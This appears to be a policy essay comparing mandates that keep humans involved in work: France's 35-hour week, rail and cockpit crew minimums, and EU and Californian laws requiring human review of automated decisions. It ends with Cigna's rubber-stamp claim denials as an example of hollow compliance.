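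The delay for small firms made a comparison possible. *The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity* (Carry, Montialoux and colleagues, 2026) compares firms with 22 to 48 employees to firms with 10 to 18, from 1994 to 2001, to measure how the two groups diverged once the rule covered only the larger ones. The paper separates the effect of the rule from that of the tax cuts by using differences between firms. Firms with many full-time staff had more hours to cut, and firms with few low-paid staff gained little from the tax relief.

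| Effect on firms covered in 2000 | Rule and tax cuts together | Rule alone (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Total hours worked | −6% | −9.5% |
| Number of jobs | No change | −4% |
| Value added (output minus bought-in inputs) | −1% | −1.6% |

Output fell far less than hours did. Carry and colleagues attribute part of the difference to a 2 percent gain in productivity, after allowing for changes in skill mix and for workforce size. *Working Time Reduction, Employment, and Productivity*, an earlier version of the study by Carry, Montialoux and colleagues, reports that firms hired enough extra higher-skilled workers to make up for that group's shorter hours, while lower-skilled workers lost both hours and jobs. The tax cuts prevented an overall loss of jobs, at a gross cost of 63 percent of a year's wages for each job saved.

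The reform did not create the jobs its supporters had hoped for, and most other studies found much the same. *The 35-hour workweek in France* (Estevão and Sá, 2008) also compared large and small firms and found no effect on total employment, though more workers changed jobs. *Using Alsace-Moselle Local Laws to Build a Difference-in-Differences Estimation Strategy* (Chemin and Wasmer) studied a region that applied the reform less strictly and found no significant difference in employment from the rest of France. *The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions* covered five European reforms between 1995 and 2007 and found that hours fell in the affected industries but employment did not rise. However, a review, *Working less for more* (Hanbury et al., 2023), found small positive effects on employment and stronger evidence of gains in workers' health and well-being.

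The small French firms were exempt from the rule for two years. If they took business from larger firms in that time, comparing the two groups would exaggerate the job losses caused by a universal rule. Carry and colleagues checked for this by comparing whole local labour markets, where business that moves between firms cancels out, and found job losses of a similar size. They also found that the rule did not drive firms out of business. The temporary exemption for small firms evidently did their larger competitors no great harm.

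The French rule was also less strict than the British one. Firms could keep staff beyond 35 hours by paying a 25 percent premium for the extra time. By 2001 the mandate had raised the share of firms on a 35-hour week by only about 35 percentage points, partly because some small firms had already switched to get the tax cut. *The Effects of reducing working hours on Employment* also reports that the working week fell by less than the government's simulations had assumed. It is easier to keep a rule's cost to the economy low when firms that find the rule expensive can pay to avoid it.

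### Waiting for rival countries

Governments tried to extend hours limits across borders in 1919, when the new International Labour Organization adopted its first convention. It limited work in industry to eight hours a day and 48 a week. Several governments were willing to ratify it only if their competitors did. France made its ratification depend on ratification by Germany and Britain. Britain refused, partly because the convention's overtime rules did not fit existing agreements between British employers and unions. Germany did not ratify either, so the French commitment never took effect.

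A conditional promise protects a state from being the only one to comply, but it also gives each named rival a veto. Suppose there are ten similar states with the values used earlier (r = 6, c = 1 and v = 3). If two refuse to join, each of the other eight has two outsiders among its nine rivals and loses about 1.3, which is less than the 2 it would lose without an agreement. But if each of the eight has promised to join only when all ten do, the agreement never starts. A promise to join once any eight have done so would avoid this, although it would not stop a member from leaving later.

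Conditional ratification is also weak evidence of what a government wants, because a government that expects its rival to refuse can promise to ratify knowing it probably won't have to. Even when governments did adopt limits, they sometimes suspended them in wartime.

### Consent to longer hours

The European Union's Working Time Directive limits the average working week to 48 hours, including overtime, but member states may let individual workers agree to exceed that limit. Britain pressed for this opt-out and made it available across its whole economy. Many of the other countries that use it restrict it to work with long periods on call, such as hospital medicine. The number of workers who sign an opt-out is a poor measure of how many work long weeks, because an employer can ask all its staff to sign as a precaution.

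One can reasonably argue that some people want the extra hours and pay, and that a rule meant to serve workers should not stop them. Mill also wanted people to be free to work longer if they chose. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the United States Supreme Court went much further and struck down a limit on bakers' hours as an interference with freedom of contract.

However, a worker gives this consent to an employer who controls her pay and prospects. The directive forbids employers to punish anyone for refusing, but a worker who never gets a promotion may find it hard to prove why. Willingness to sign can also become a signal, like an associate's billable hours. If an employer prefers applicants who sign, those who would rather not will sign too, and the competition resumes that the limit was supposed to end. The Lancashire millowners collected signatures in the same way for petitions in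 which workers complained about the Ten Hours Act, and one signatory later explained that he would have lost his job if he had refused.

An opt-out does less damage when few people use it and when the person asking for consent has little power over the person giving it. Customer opt-outs could also weaken a human-involvement mandate. Suppose a law entitles patients to have a person decide their insurance claims but lets them waive that right. An insurer could offer a discount to those who waive it. Its rivals would have to match the discount, and patients who wanted a person to decide would soon be paying extra.

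### How human involvement differs

Working hours are unusually easy to count, but Parliament did not stop mills from hiding them until 1853. It did so by regulating who could be in the mill after six, which an inspector could see. A regulator could try something similar for human review of insurance refusals by limiting each reviewer to 40 cases in an eight-hour day, which would leave 12 minutes for each case. The limit would not show whether the reviewer thought about each case or simply waited before approving the machine's decision.

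Employers also continued to depend on the workers whom hours limits protected. Men in the mills had no legal right to a shorter day, but they got one because the work could not go on without women and children. When some millowners offered higher pay for overtime in 1859 and 1860, the spinners refused to work more than 60 hours a week, and the experiment ended. An insurer that keeps a claims reviewer only because the law requires it may not want her labor at all, so she has much less bargaining power than the spinners had.

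Faster machines also made a ten-hour limit easier to bear, because they helped mills make up for the lost hours. Better AI has the opposite effect on a human-involvement mandate, because it increases the absolute loss from keeping people involved.

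## What happens to crew minimums when machines can do the work?

Trains and aircraft have needed fewer crew with each generation of equipment, so rules on crew size show what happens to a mandate as machines take over the work it protects.

American trains had crews of around five people in the 1960s and two in the 1990s, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). Those two are usually an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who leads the crew, looks after the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with anything unusual.

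Some states tried to slow the decline with full-crew laws, which set a minimum number of people for each train. Railroads called this featherbedding, meaning they had to pay for labour nobody needed. The usual example was the fireman, who had tended the boiler of a steam locomotive. Diesel locomotives had no fire to tend, but many still carried a fireman. Unions answered that he was a second lookout and could take over if the engineer collapsed. They were now defending the value of a spare person rather than the fireman's original task, and they defend the conductor in much the same way today.

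### The two-person rule

In July 2013, tank cars from a crude oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The explosions and fires killed 47 people and forced 2,000 to leave the area. A month later the US rail safety regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), asked an advisory committee whether crew size affects safety. The committee's working group could not agree. In 2016 the FRA proposed a two-person minimum anyway, while admitting that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more dangerous.

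The agency withdrew the proposal in 2019, during the first Trump administration, because it still had no such statistics. It also declared that states could not set their own minimums. The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, threw out that order in 2021. The court found that the FRA had in effect authorised one-person trains across the country without proper notice or answering the safety concerns that most commenters had raised.

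The FRA proposed a crew minimum again in 2022 and received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5 percent of them in favour of a rule. The final rule, issued in April 2024, requires two people on most trains but gives railroads several ways to run with one.

| Railroad | What it must do to run one-person trains |
|---|---|
| Small or mid-sized, and already doing so for at least two years when the rule took effect | Notify the FRA and adopt set safety procedures. It may go on carrying hazardous materials |
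| Small or mid-sized, starting now, without hazardous materials | The same |
| Among the largest, or any railroad starting now with hazardous materials | Submit a risk assessment, wait for public comment and win FRA approval |

To approve a one-person operation, the FRA must find it "as safe or safer" than one with two people. The agency had first proposed a vaguer standard, "consistent with railroad safety". It also dropped a flat ban on carrying hazardous materials with a one-person crew. Small railroads that use the exemptions must eventually fit an alerter, a device that sounds an alarm and then brakes the train if the engineer stops responding.

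The exemptions for small railroads probably do the large ones little competitive harm, since many small railroads feed traffic to the large ones instead of competing with them. Trucking is a greater competitive threat. The railroads' trade association used a study to warn the FRA that automation could give trucking a labour-cost advantage over trains that had to carry two people. A crew rule that binds every railroad still doesn't cover trucking. If freight moved to the roads as a result, the effect on safety would depend partly on how safe the trucks were.

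### The argument over evidence

Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the rule, but the Eleventh Circuit upheld it two to one on 11 August 2026. FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule* lists seven industry arguments, all of which the majority rejected. The two most relevant here concern whether a second person makes trains safer and what that person costs.

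The railroads' best point was that the FRA had not identified any accident caused by having one person aboard instead of two. Judge Elizabeth Branch reviewed the agency's evidence in her dissent. Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew had contributed to the Lac-Mégantic disaster. The other accident the FRA relied on, at Casselton, North Dakota, involved two trains, with crews of two and three. Six research reports described how crew members think and work together, but none showed that trains with two people had fewer accidents. Oliver Wyman, a consulting firm hired by the railroads' association, also found no concrete evidence that they did.

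The FRA noted that the rate of accidents caused by human error rose by more than 40 percent between 2013 and 2022. This is weak support for requiring a second crew member, because most trains already had one in those years.

The majority replied that a safety regulator may act before it has statistics. Judge Robin Rosenbaum quoted an earlier opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice: "An agency need not suffer the flood before building the levee." She also found good reasons to think a second person helps. Some freight trains are nearly three miles long, and a lone engineer who walks back to inspect a car leaves the locomotive empty. Positive Train Control, an automatic system that prevents certain collisions and derailments, does not perform eight of the conductor's safety functions. A former engineer testified that a small child on the track had not responded to his horn and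 bell. His conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive to warn the child, and the engineer credited the conductor with saving the child's life.

Accident records could hardly have settled the dispute, because disasters are so rare. Suppose trains with two-person crews have one catastrophic accident for every 100 million miles. If one-person trains had the same rate, they would have about a 5 percent chance (e⁻³) of covering 300 million miles without a catastrophe. A regulator who wanted 95 percent confidence that one-person trains were no more dangerous would therefore need to see them run at least 300 million miles without a catastrophe. At 10 million miles a year, that would take 30 years, and a railroad whose one-person trains were exactly as safe would still have only a 5 percent chance of meeting the standard.

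The railroads called the "as safe or safer" standard "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice". The rule requires a risk assessment that lists each hazard and how the railroad will deal with it. The railroads would be right if the FRA demanded proof from accident records instead. A railroad can produce a risk assessment in months, but the result depends heavily on the judgment of the officials who read it. The majority dismissed as speculation the suspicion that the FRA would always find a reason to refuse.

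### Who pays for the second person?

The Federal Railroad Administration estimated that its crew-size rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years. The estimate includes equipment, paperwork and administration, but not wages for second crew members. The agency reasoned that the largest railroads already used two-person crews and that any railroad wanting a smaller crew could apply for approval.

Branch thought it absurd to require labour and leave out its cost. A railroad has to pay the second crew member while it waits for approval to run without one, and has to keep paying if it is refused. The majority answered that the law did not require a cost-benefit analysis and that the railroads had not shown that the omitted wages were large. The FRA's 2016 estimate had included these wages, which after exceptions came to only about $2 million of a possible $27.7 million over ten years.

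Branch has the stronger economic argument, whatever the law requires. The rule can keep people on trains only by making railroads pay wages they would otherwise save. At the hearing, the FRA acknowledged that it expected two-person crews to remain the norm. If they do, most railroads will eventually be paying people they would otherwise have removed, and those wages are the main cost of the rule.

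The railroads' opposition also suggests that their owners see little value in a second crew member. The case for the rule therefore depends on its benefit to others, such as people who live beside the track, which the FRA could not quantify because it lacked data.

The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* adds that the rule will deter railroads from adopting technology that would improve safety. The group supported the railroads in court. Its concern is plausible where much of the return on an investment would come from saving a wage. The approval route weakens the objection only if railroads believe they can get approval.

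The rule has survived a change of government. The second Trump administration defended it in court, and BLET, the union of locomotive engineers and trainmen, gave it full credit for doing so. In September the railroad groups asked the whole Eleventh Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had expanded agency power, contrary to Supreme Court precedent (Curley, 2026).

### One pilot in the cockpit

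Airlines have already removed one member of the cockpit crew. A flight engineer used to sit behind the two pilots and manage the engines, fuel and electrical systems. Automatic systems took over most of that work, and a US task force on crew size accepted new airliners designed for two pilots. The job disappeared as airlines replaced their older aircraft.

Manufacturers now want to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise, the long middle part of a flight, while the other sleeps. Long-haul flights could then carry fewer pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) presents the findings. The researchers reviewed earlier research, interviewed people in the industry, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator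 experiments, one on sleep and boredom and the other on normal flight and equipment failures. They then compared the crew's tasks under the new and present arrangements, scenario by scenario.

They found several hazards:

- A colleague notices that a pilot has become incapacitated after about 90 seconds on average, according to one simulator study. Cameras and body sensors are less accurate. Software that looks for illogical control inputs may notice nothing for a long time, because a pilot in cruise often has no inputs to make.
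- A pilot who has just woken can be groggy for up to 35 minutes. The simulator crews showed no clear loss of performance, but few took part. Most found it hard to follow the rule that the woken pilot must wait before helping, and several thought it unrealistic.
- Nobody checks the work of a pilot who is alone. The researchers found no procedure or technology that fully replaces the second pilot here.
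- Healthy pilots use the toilet a little more than every two hours on average. The simulated solo periods lasted two and a half, and the lone pilot would have to stay strapped in throughout.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than saying that the arrangement is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given details of the systems meant to help the lone pilot, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would work. They also expected little economic benefit from changing the crew rules unless regulators also let crews work longer duty periods in return for the extra rest.

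The companion study *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) considered having only one pilot from take-off to landing. It cites American records from the 1980s of 51 cases in which an airline pilot became incapacitated and the other pilot landed safely. Among charter and similar flights there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of a second pilot if lone pilots who recovered in time never entered the accident data, but the 51 safe landings are still hard to dismiss as evidence for that advantage.

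Sudden medical incapacitation is rare, at about 0.45 cases per 10 million flight hours. But pilots who answered the project's survey reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 hours, or more than 40,000 times as often. The survey didn't define the term, and some of these colleagues may just have been very tired. Even if the true figure is far lower, a second pilot may matter more for catching ordinary lapses than for taking over from someone who has collapsed.

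To do without that second pilot, an aircraft would have to detect the lone pilot's incapacitation almost at once, choose an airport and land there by itself, which the companion study observes would require it to be capable of autonomous flight. The remaining pilot would mostly watch, then have to make difficult decisions at short notice. Boredom and automation bias (accepting a machine's output without adequate checking) could make that pilot less useful when they had to step in.

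IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA, which represent pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers, opposed both changes in *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a paper submitted to the UN's civil aviation body in August 2025. They argue that two people side by side share an understanding of the flight and notice each other's errors, partly through gestures and other unspoken signals. They also accuse the promoters of wanting cheaper labour more than safer flights. The paper presents the 2025 conclusion as EASA's own, although the study carries a disclaimer that its views are those of its authors.

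The federations' most original argument for keeping a second pilot is about training. Junior pilots learn by flying with experienced ones, many of whom will soon retire. A machine could match the second pilot's safety record without preparing anyone to become a captain, so the argument holds for as long as aircraft need captains, however good the autopilot becomes.

### When an exemption goes wrong

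The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had issued exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets that were designed for two and weighed more than 12,500 pounds. On 28 September 2026 it announced that it would issue no more of these exemptions and would rescind those that remained (National Law Review, 2026).

The FAA had reviewed 18 years of accidents. Among jets flown by one pilot, these Citations had accidents at about twice the rate of related Cessna jets certified under the standards for smaller aircraft. This suggests that a person flying alone does worse in an aircraft meant for two, although the FAA had to make assumptions about how many pilots were aboard. Differences in aircraft age or owner experience might also explain part of the gap. Because neither group had a second pilot, the comparison does not show how many accidents one would have prevented.

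The exemptions depended on training and checks to establish that each pilot could fly alone. An FAA review that began in 2024 found incomplete records, training on devices that the exemptions did not permit, and improper checks by examiners, including falsified records. After 13 of the 14 exemption holders it reviewed failed to answer its requests or broke the conditions, the FAA rescinded their exemptions or refused to extend them.

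A rule that lets competitors drop a person after passing a test gives them a reason to cheat on it. The FRA's approval process for trains has some protection against this, because the public can comment on each application and approved railroads must report safety data every year. But the railroads supply most of the information.

The FAA could restore the second pilot fairly easily because cockpits still had a second seat and airlines still had pilots trained to use it. If manufacturers built airliners for one pilot and airlines stopped training second pilots, a regulator that later changed its mind would find the second pilot much harder to restore.

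### A rule that contains its own ending

Each of these rules requires people only as a means to safety, so it loses its justification once a smaller crew is shown to be as safe. Once a railroad shows that one person is as safe as two, the FRA has no remaining ground for requiring the second. If an empty locomotive later proves as safe as an occupied one, the FRA has no ground for requiring an engineer either.

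How soon this happens depends on who has to prove what. In 2019 the FRA lacked evidence that one-person crews were less safe, and it dropped the minimum. In 2024 it relied on largely the same research and required the biggest railroads to show that one-person crews were safe enough. With so little data, whichever side has to supply the proof is likely to lose. The pilots' federations want a stricter test, in which any change to the two-pilot standard must improve safety and not merely preserve it.

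A mandate can also make this evidence scarce. If every train must have a crew of two, nobody learns how trains with a crew of one would perform. The exempt short lines provide some experience, but a short local train without hazardous cargo is a poor guide to a three-mile train carrying hazardous chemicals. Regulators could allow limited trials on quieter routes, at some risk to the people who live along them.

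How a crew rule ends also affects competition. The FRA approves one-person crews one railroad at a time. The first large railroad to win approval will pay one wage on each approved train while its rivals still pay two, so the railroads still bound by the rule will again be at a competitive disadvantage. They will then have a strong reason to seek approval too, even if they would have preferred to keep their crews as they were. A regulator could avoid this by changing the minimum for all railroads on the same date, but it would have to make careful operators wait for the rest or free careless ones too early.

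### Requiring a crew for its own sake

The unions' strongest safety argument is that people can handle events nobody anticipated. A risk assessment can compare a machine with the conductor's known duties, but it is less likely to include running along the front of a moving locomotive to save a child. The railroads' best reply is that such anecdotes count only the successes, since nobody collects stories about a second person who distracted the engineer. They can add that money spent on a second wage is not available for better brakes or track. Both arguments are about what prevents accidents, so better evidence could in principle persuade either side.

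BLET wants Congress to make the protection permanent by requiring a certified engineer and a certified conductor on each train. Its president, Mark Wallace, distinguished "protecting a number" from protecting "the qualified professionals who perform the work". Under such a law, railroads could not qualify for an exemption by passing a test. But BLET justifies the law by safety, so if machines became safer than crews, the law would outlast its justification. Critics could then fairly revive the charge of featherbedding.

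To answer them, a supporter would have to claim that a person should be aboard even if the person prevents no accidents, or makes the train less safe. If fully automatic trains would kill 20 people a year and crewed trains 25, anyone who defended the crew for its own sake would have to tell the public what was worth five lives a year. The FRA could not adopt a rule on those grounds, because its power to regulate comes from a law about safety, so legislators would have to make the case openly.

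Protecting jobs would not be enough to justify a crew minimum once machines can do the work. Society may owe something to a conductor whose work disappears, but it can pay her a pension or retrain her without keeping her on the train. Defenders of the minimum would have to argue that a person ought to make some of the decisions in transport. That is hard to believe about watching signals on a freight line, but easier to believe about a captain who orders the restraint of a violent passenger or decides whether someone's medical emergency justifies turning a full aircraft round, since people may reasonably want a human being to make those choices and answer for them. But this is only a reason to keep one person in command.

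## What do laws on automated decisions require of a person?

An inspector can check a crew rule by counting the people in the cab. Laws on automated decisions have to specify something harder to see, which is the part a person plays in reaching a decision. In a survey of American bills, Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, found requirements for "oversight", "meaningful review", "affirmative review" and "intervention", among others. Most such laws take one of four forms, listed here from weakest to strongest:

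- a right to ask for human review after the machine has decided
- a ban on decisions made by a machine alone
- a duty to corroborate the machine's output
- a reservation of the decision to a licensed professional.

Suppose a warehouse company uses software to score its packers. A manager moves one packer to heavier goods, and her packing rate falls. The software, whose data do not include the move, recommends dismissing her. The company's obligations then depend on which form of law applies.

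### A right to ask for review

Under a right to review, the company can let the software dismiss the packer, and a person has to reconsider the decision only if she objects. If the company dismisses 1,000 people a year and 50 of them object, it has to carry out 50 reviews. Someone who needs another job quickly, or who doesn't realise that software made the decision, may never ask for a review.

The United Kingdom moved close to this form with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. British data protection law used to prohibit most significant decisions made solely by machine. The Act now allows them in most cases if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. Employment law may also require a fair procedure before a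 dismissal.

The British right applies to all employers, but it does little to help one that wants managers to decide every dismissal. That employer pays for 1,000 human decisions while its rivals pay for 50. A rule that binds everyone removes the competitive cost only of the human involvement it requires, and this one requires very little.

### A ban on decisions by machine alone

The European Union's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is stricter. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. There are three exceptions:

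- **Contract.** The decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person.
- **Law.** EU or national law authorises the decision and includes safeguards for the person.
- **Consent.** The person has explicitly agreed.

The ban does not apply when an organisation relies on contract or consent, but the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It therefore has to provide human review only if the person asks for it.

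A manager would therefore normally have to decide whether to dismiss the packer. The company could hardly claim that an automated decision was necessary when a manager could make it, and European regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to something their employer wants. Lenders can automate more freely, because the GDPR's ban doesn't cover decisions to which the customer has consented. A bank can offer instant automated decisions to customers who agree to them, and a rival that insists on loan officers must then compete with that service, even though the GDPR binds both banks.

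A company might also try to escape the ban by having an employee sign off on a score another firm produced. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused OQ a loan, OQ asked SCHUFA to explain its data. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but it kept the weight of each factor secret and said that its clients made the lending decisions.

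The Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make or end a contract. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* reports that the Court noted that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". If only the bank had counted as making a decision, applicants would have had little protection, because the bank might have been unable to explain a score that the credit agency had calculated.

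By the same reasoning, if the warehouse company buys its scores from a software vendor and managers dismiss nearly everyone who scores below a cutoff, the vendor may be making prohibited decisions even though a manager signs every letter. The Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A high rate of agreement is ambiguous, because managers may have approved the scores without thinking or checked them and found them sound.

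According to Michalsons, the Court left the German court to decide whether national law allowed SCHUFA's scoring. Because the regulation makes an exception for national law, competitors in different member states may face different rules.

The European Commission proposed relaxing Article 22 in November 2025. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, both criticised the plan as a move away from the general ban. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, member governments removed the change from their first compromise draft. They agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* describes the changes in that position and mentions none to Article 22. The existing ban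 still applies, but its future is not settled, since negotiations will begin only once the European Parliament has its own position.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its results, stop it, and watch for automation bias in themselves. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

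The Act classes software that companies use to decide promotions or dismissals as high-risk. The packer's employer would need a trained manager with the power to reject the software's recommendation, and the vendor would have to make that possible. But Article 14 does not generally require the manager to examine each case before the company acts. That requirement comes from the GDPR. The Act comes closest to requiring a minimum crew in its exception for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

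None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU adopted an amending law on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until those dates, a firm that introduces the required oversight early bears a cost that its rivals can put off.

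Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, which leaves out many uses of AI, and the Act excludes military systems. The Act does cover foreign developers if people use their systems' output in the EU. However, a European firm that has to pay for oversight at home may compete in other markets with firms that do not.

### A duty to corroborate

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output to discipline or dismiss the employee.

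The ban on relying solely on a system may change little by itself. Supporters of the bill cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60 percent of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and a fifth of those let it make final decisions without human input. If the survey is right, only about 12 percent of all managers let AI make final decisions alone. The duty to corroborate could affect many more employers, depending on what "primarily" means. The law does not define the word, and this will probably lead to litigation, according to National Law Review.

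In the packer's case, the reviewer could consult supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, her work, peer reviews or witnesses. If he spoke to her manager, he would learn about the heavier goods, and the company could not use the misleading score to dismiss her. But the law also lets him corroborate the decision with the data that produced the score, so he could confirm that her packing rate had fallen and approve the dismissal without learning about the heavier goods. A June version of the bill would have required an "independent investigation", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026).

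If the company dismisses her after relying primarily on the software, it must send her a separate notice in plain language. The notice must state that the company relied primarily on the software and that a person corroborated the output. It must also give her a contact and tell her that the company may not retaliate against her for using her rights. She can then ask for a description of her data that the software used.

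An employer that decides it did not rely primarily on the system does not have to notify the person affected, who may therefore never learn that software was involved. The law partly makes up for this. Once someone shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the rules.

The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. Suppose corroboration costs $120 and officials catch one violation in ten. An employer that skips corroboration saves $120 and faces an expected penalty of $50. Officials would have to catch 24 percent of violations for the penalty alone to deter the employer. Prosecutors may also seek punitive damages and legal fees, which could add much more.

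CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill also allowed workers to sue for damages. Employees may still try to bring claims under a state law that lets them enforce the labour code, according to National Law Review.

SB 947 grew out of a broader bill, SB 7, that Newsom vetoed in October 2025. He objected to notices about "even the most innocuous tools" and to limits on the use of customer ratings. The legislature narrowed SB 947 before and after the June hearing.

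| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947 in June 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decisions for which employers must involve a person or give notice** | Nearly all employment decisions, including hiring | Discipline, dismissal and deactivation | Discipline and dismissal |
| **People protected** | Employees and independent contractors | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| **When employers must give notice** | Before use in most cases, as well as after | After use | After use |

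Dropping contractors from coverage matters most for competition. An app-based company can in effect dismiss a driver by deactivating them, which means cutting off their access to the platform. A delivery firm with employees must now corroborate such a decision, but a rival that uses independent contractors does not have to. Uber and Lyft opposed the June version, which would have covered contractors.

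The law applies to public and private employers of any size (CDF Labor Law, 2026), though some work under federal aviation and defence contracts is exempt. A union and an employer can also waive it in a collective agreement that protects workers from algorithmic management. A union has more power to refuse a waiver than an individual worker does, so this waiver is less likely to become a routine condition of getting a job.

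The state border matters more for some businesses than for others. A company that promises same-day delivery in Los Angeles needs a warehouse nearby, and so do its competitors. A call centre can serve the same customers from Nevada.

### Decisions reserved to a licensed professional

No profession has an exclusive right to dismiss people, but a hypothetical law could allow only a licensed employment officer to dismiss the packer. Software could still collect her records and suggest an outcome, but the officer would have to make the judgment. The officer could also lose their licence for doing the job badly, which would give them a personal stake that an ordinary reviewer may not have.

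Health care already has many rules of this kind. California's AB 1979, which Newsom also signed on 30 September, bars clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person. They also can't use AI to direct unlicensed staff in such work. When AI informs a patient's care, they must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment", according to the signed text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026).

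According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the stricter April version required providers to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on a system's output and that a professional actually exercised independent judgment when approving one. Under the final wording, a doctor who accepts every recommendation unread may still have retained the ability to disagree. The separate ban on AI performing licensed functions limits this loophole, but a regulator would have to show that the machine was acting independently even though a doctor had signed the chart.

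Medical boards can act against doctors who break the law, and licensing boards can seek court orders against unlicensed practice. The law does not cover reminders, record updates or other communication that needs no professional judgment. A rule that reserves work for licensed professionals extends only as far as the licensing rules behind it. On the same day, Newsom vetoed SB 903, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). That bill would have required a licensed professional to assess AI decisions about mental health therapy. Rhode Island has enacted a law that forbids using AI to replace therapeutic functions, as Khan reports, so the two states differ on how far to protect the same kind of work.

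According to Rinehart, seven states passed laws in the past year that require human involvement in decisions about insurance coverage or reimbursement. Besides the Iowa, Georgia and Utah laws described earlier, Khan cites a Washington law that requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a health benefit. She also reports that Texas prohibits using algorithms to deny benefits. An insurer in Washington can therefore start with an algorithm's denial and look for a physician to confirm it, whereas in Texas, by her account, people must make the decision to deny themselves.

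State borders weaken these laws less than they weaken SB 947, because a state can regulate the policies sold to its residents wherever the insurer's offices are. The larger gap is that federal law generally shields employers' health plans from state insurance rules when the employers pay for their workers' care themselves instead of buying insurance. An insurer that must pay doctors to review refusals can therefore lose corporate customers to a self-funded plan in the same city, whose administrator may be free to automate refusals.

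## Does the required reviewer actually decide?

An insurer in Washington could try to meet its new duty by paying a physician to study each refusal, or by paying one to click a button. Hollow compliance means meeting the letter of a mandate while the person involved has no real influence on the outcome. Competition encourages it for the same reason it encourages delegation. A reviewer needs time, information and the authority to act on her conclusion, and her employer pays for all three. If the law requires only that she be present, a firm can save that money and charge less than rivals that spend it.

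In the earlier model, where r = 6, c = 1 and v = 3, a firm that openly breaks a mandate gains 4 but risks a penalty. A firm whose reviewers approve every case within a second gains almost 4 and risks very little, because its records list a human reviewer for every case. When all firms do this, each ends up about 2 worse off than with real review, and the mandate has achieved little beyond keeping a few reviewers employed.

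### A refusal every 1.2 seconds

Many American states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled some of these reviews with a program that flagged any test or treatment not on Cigna's accepted list for the patient's diagnosis. According to former employees, doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took only 10 seconds.

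Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, according to internal records, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, they would have needed 25,000 hours. That is two months of full-time work for about 72 people, while 100 hours is less than a third of what one person would work in that time. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had handled.

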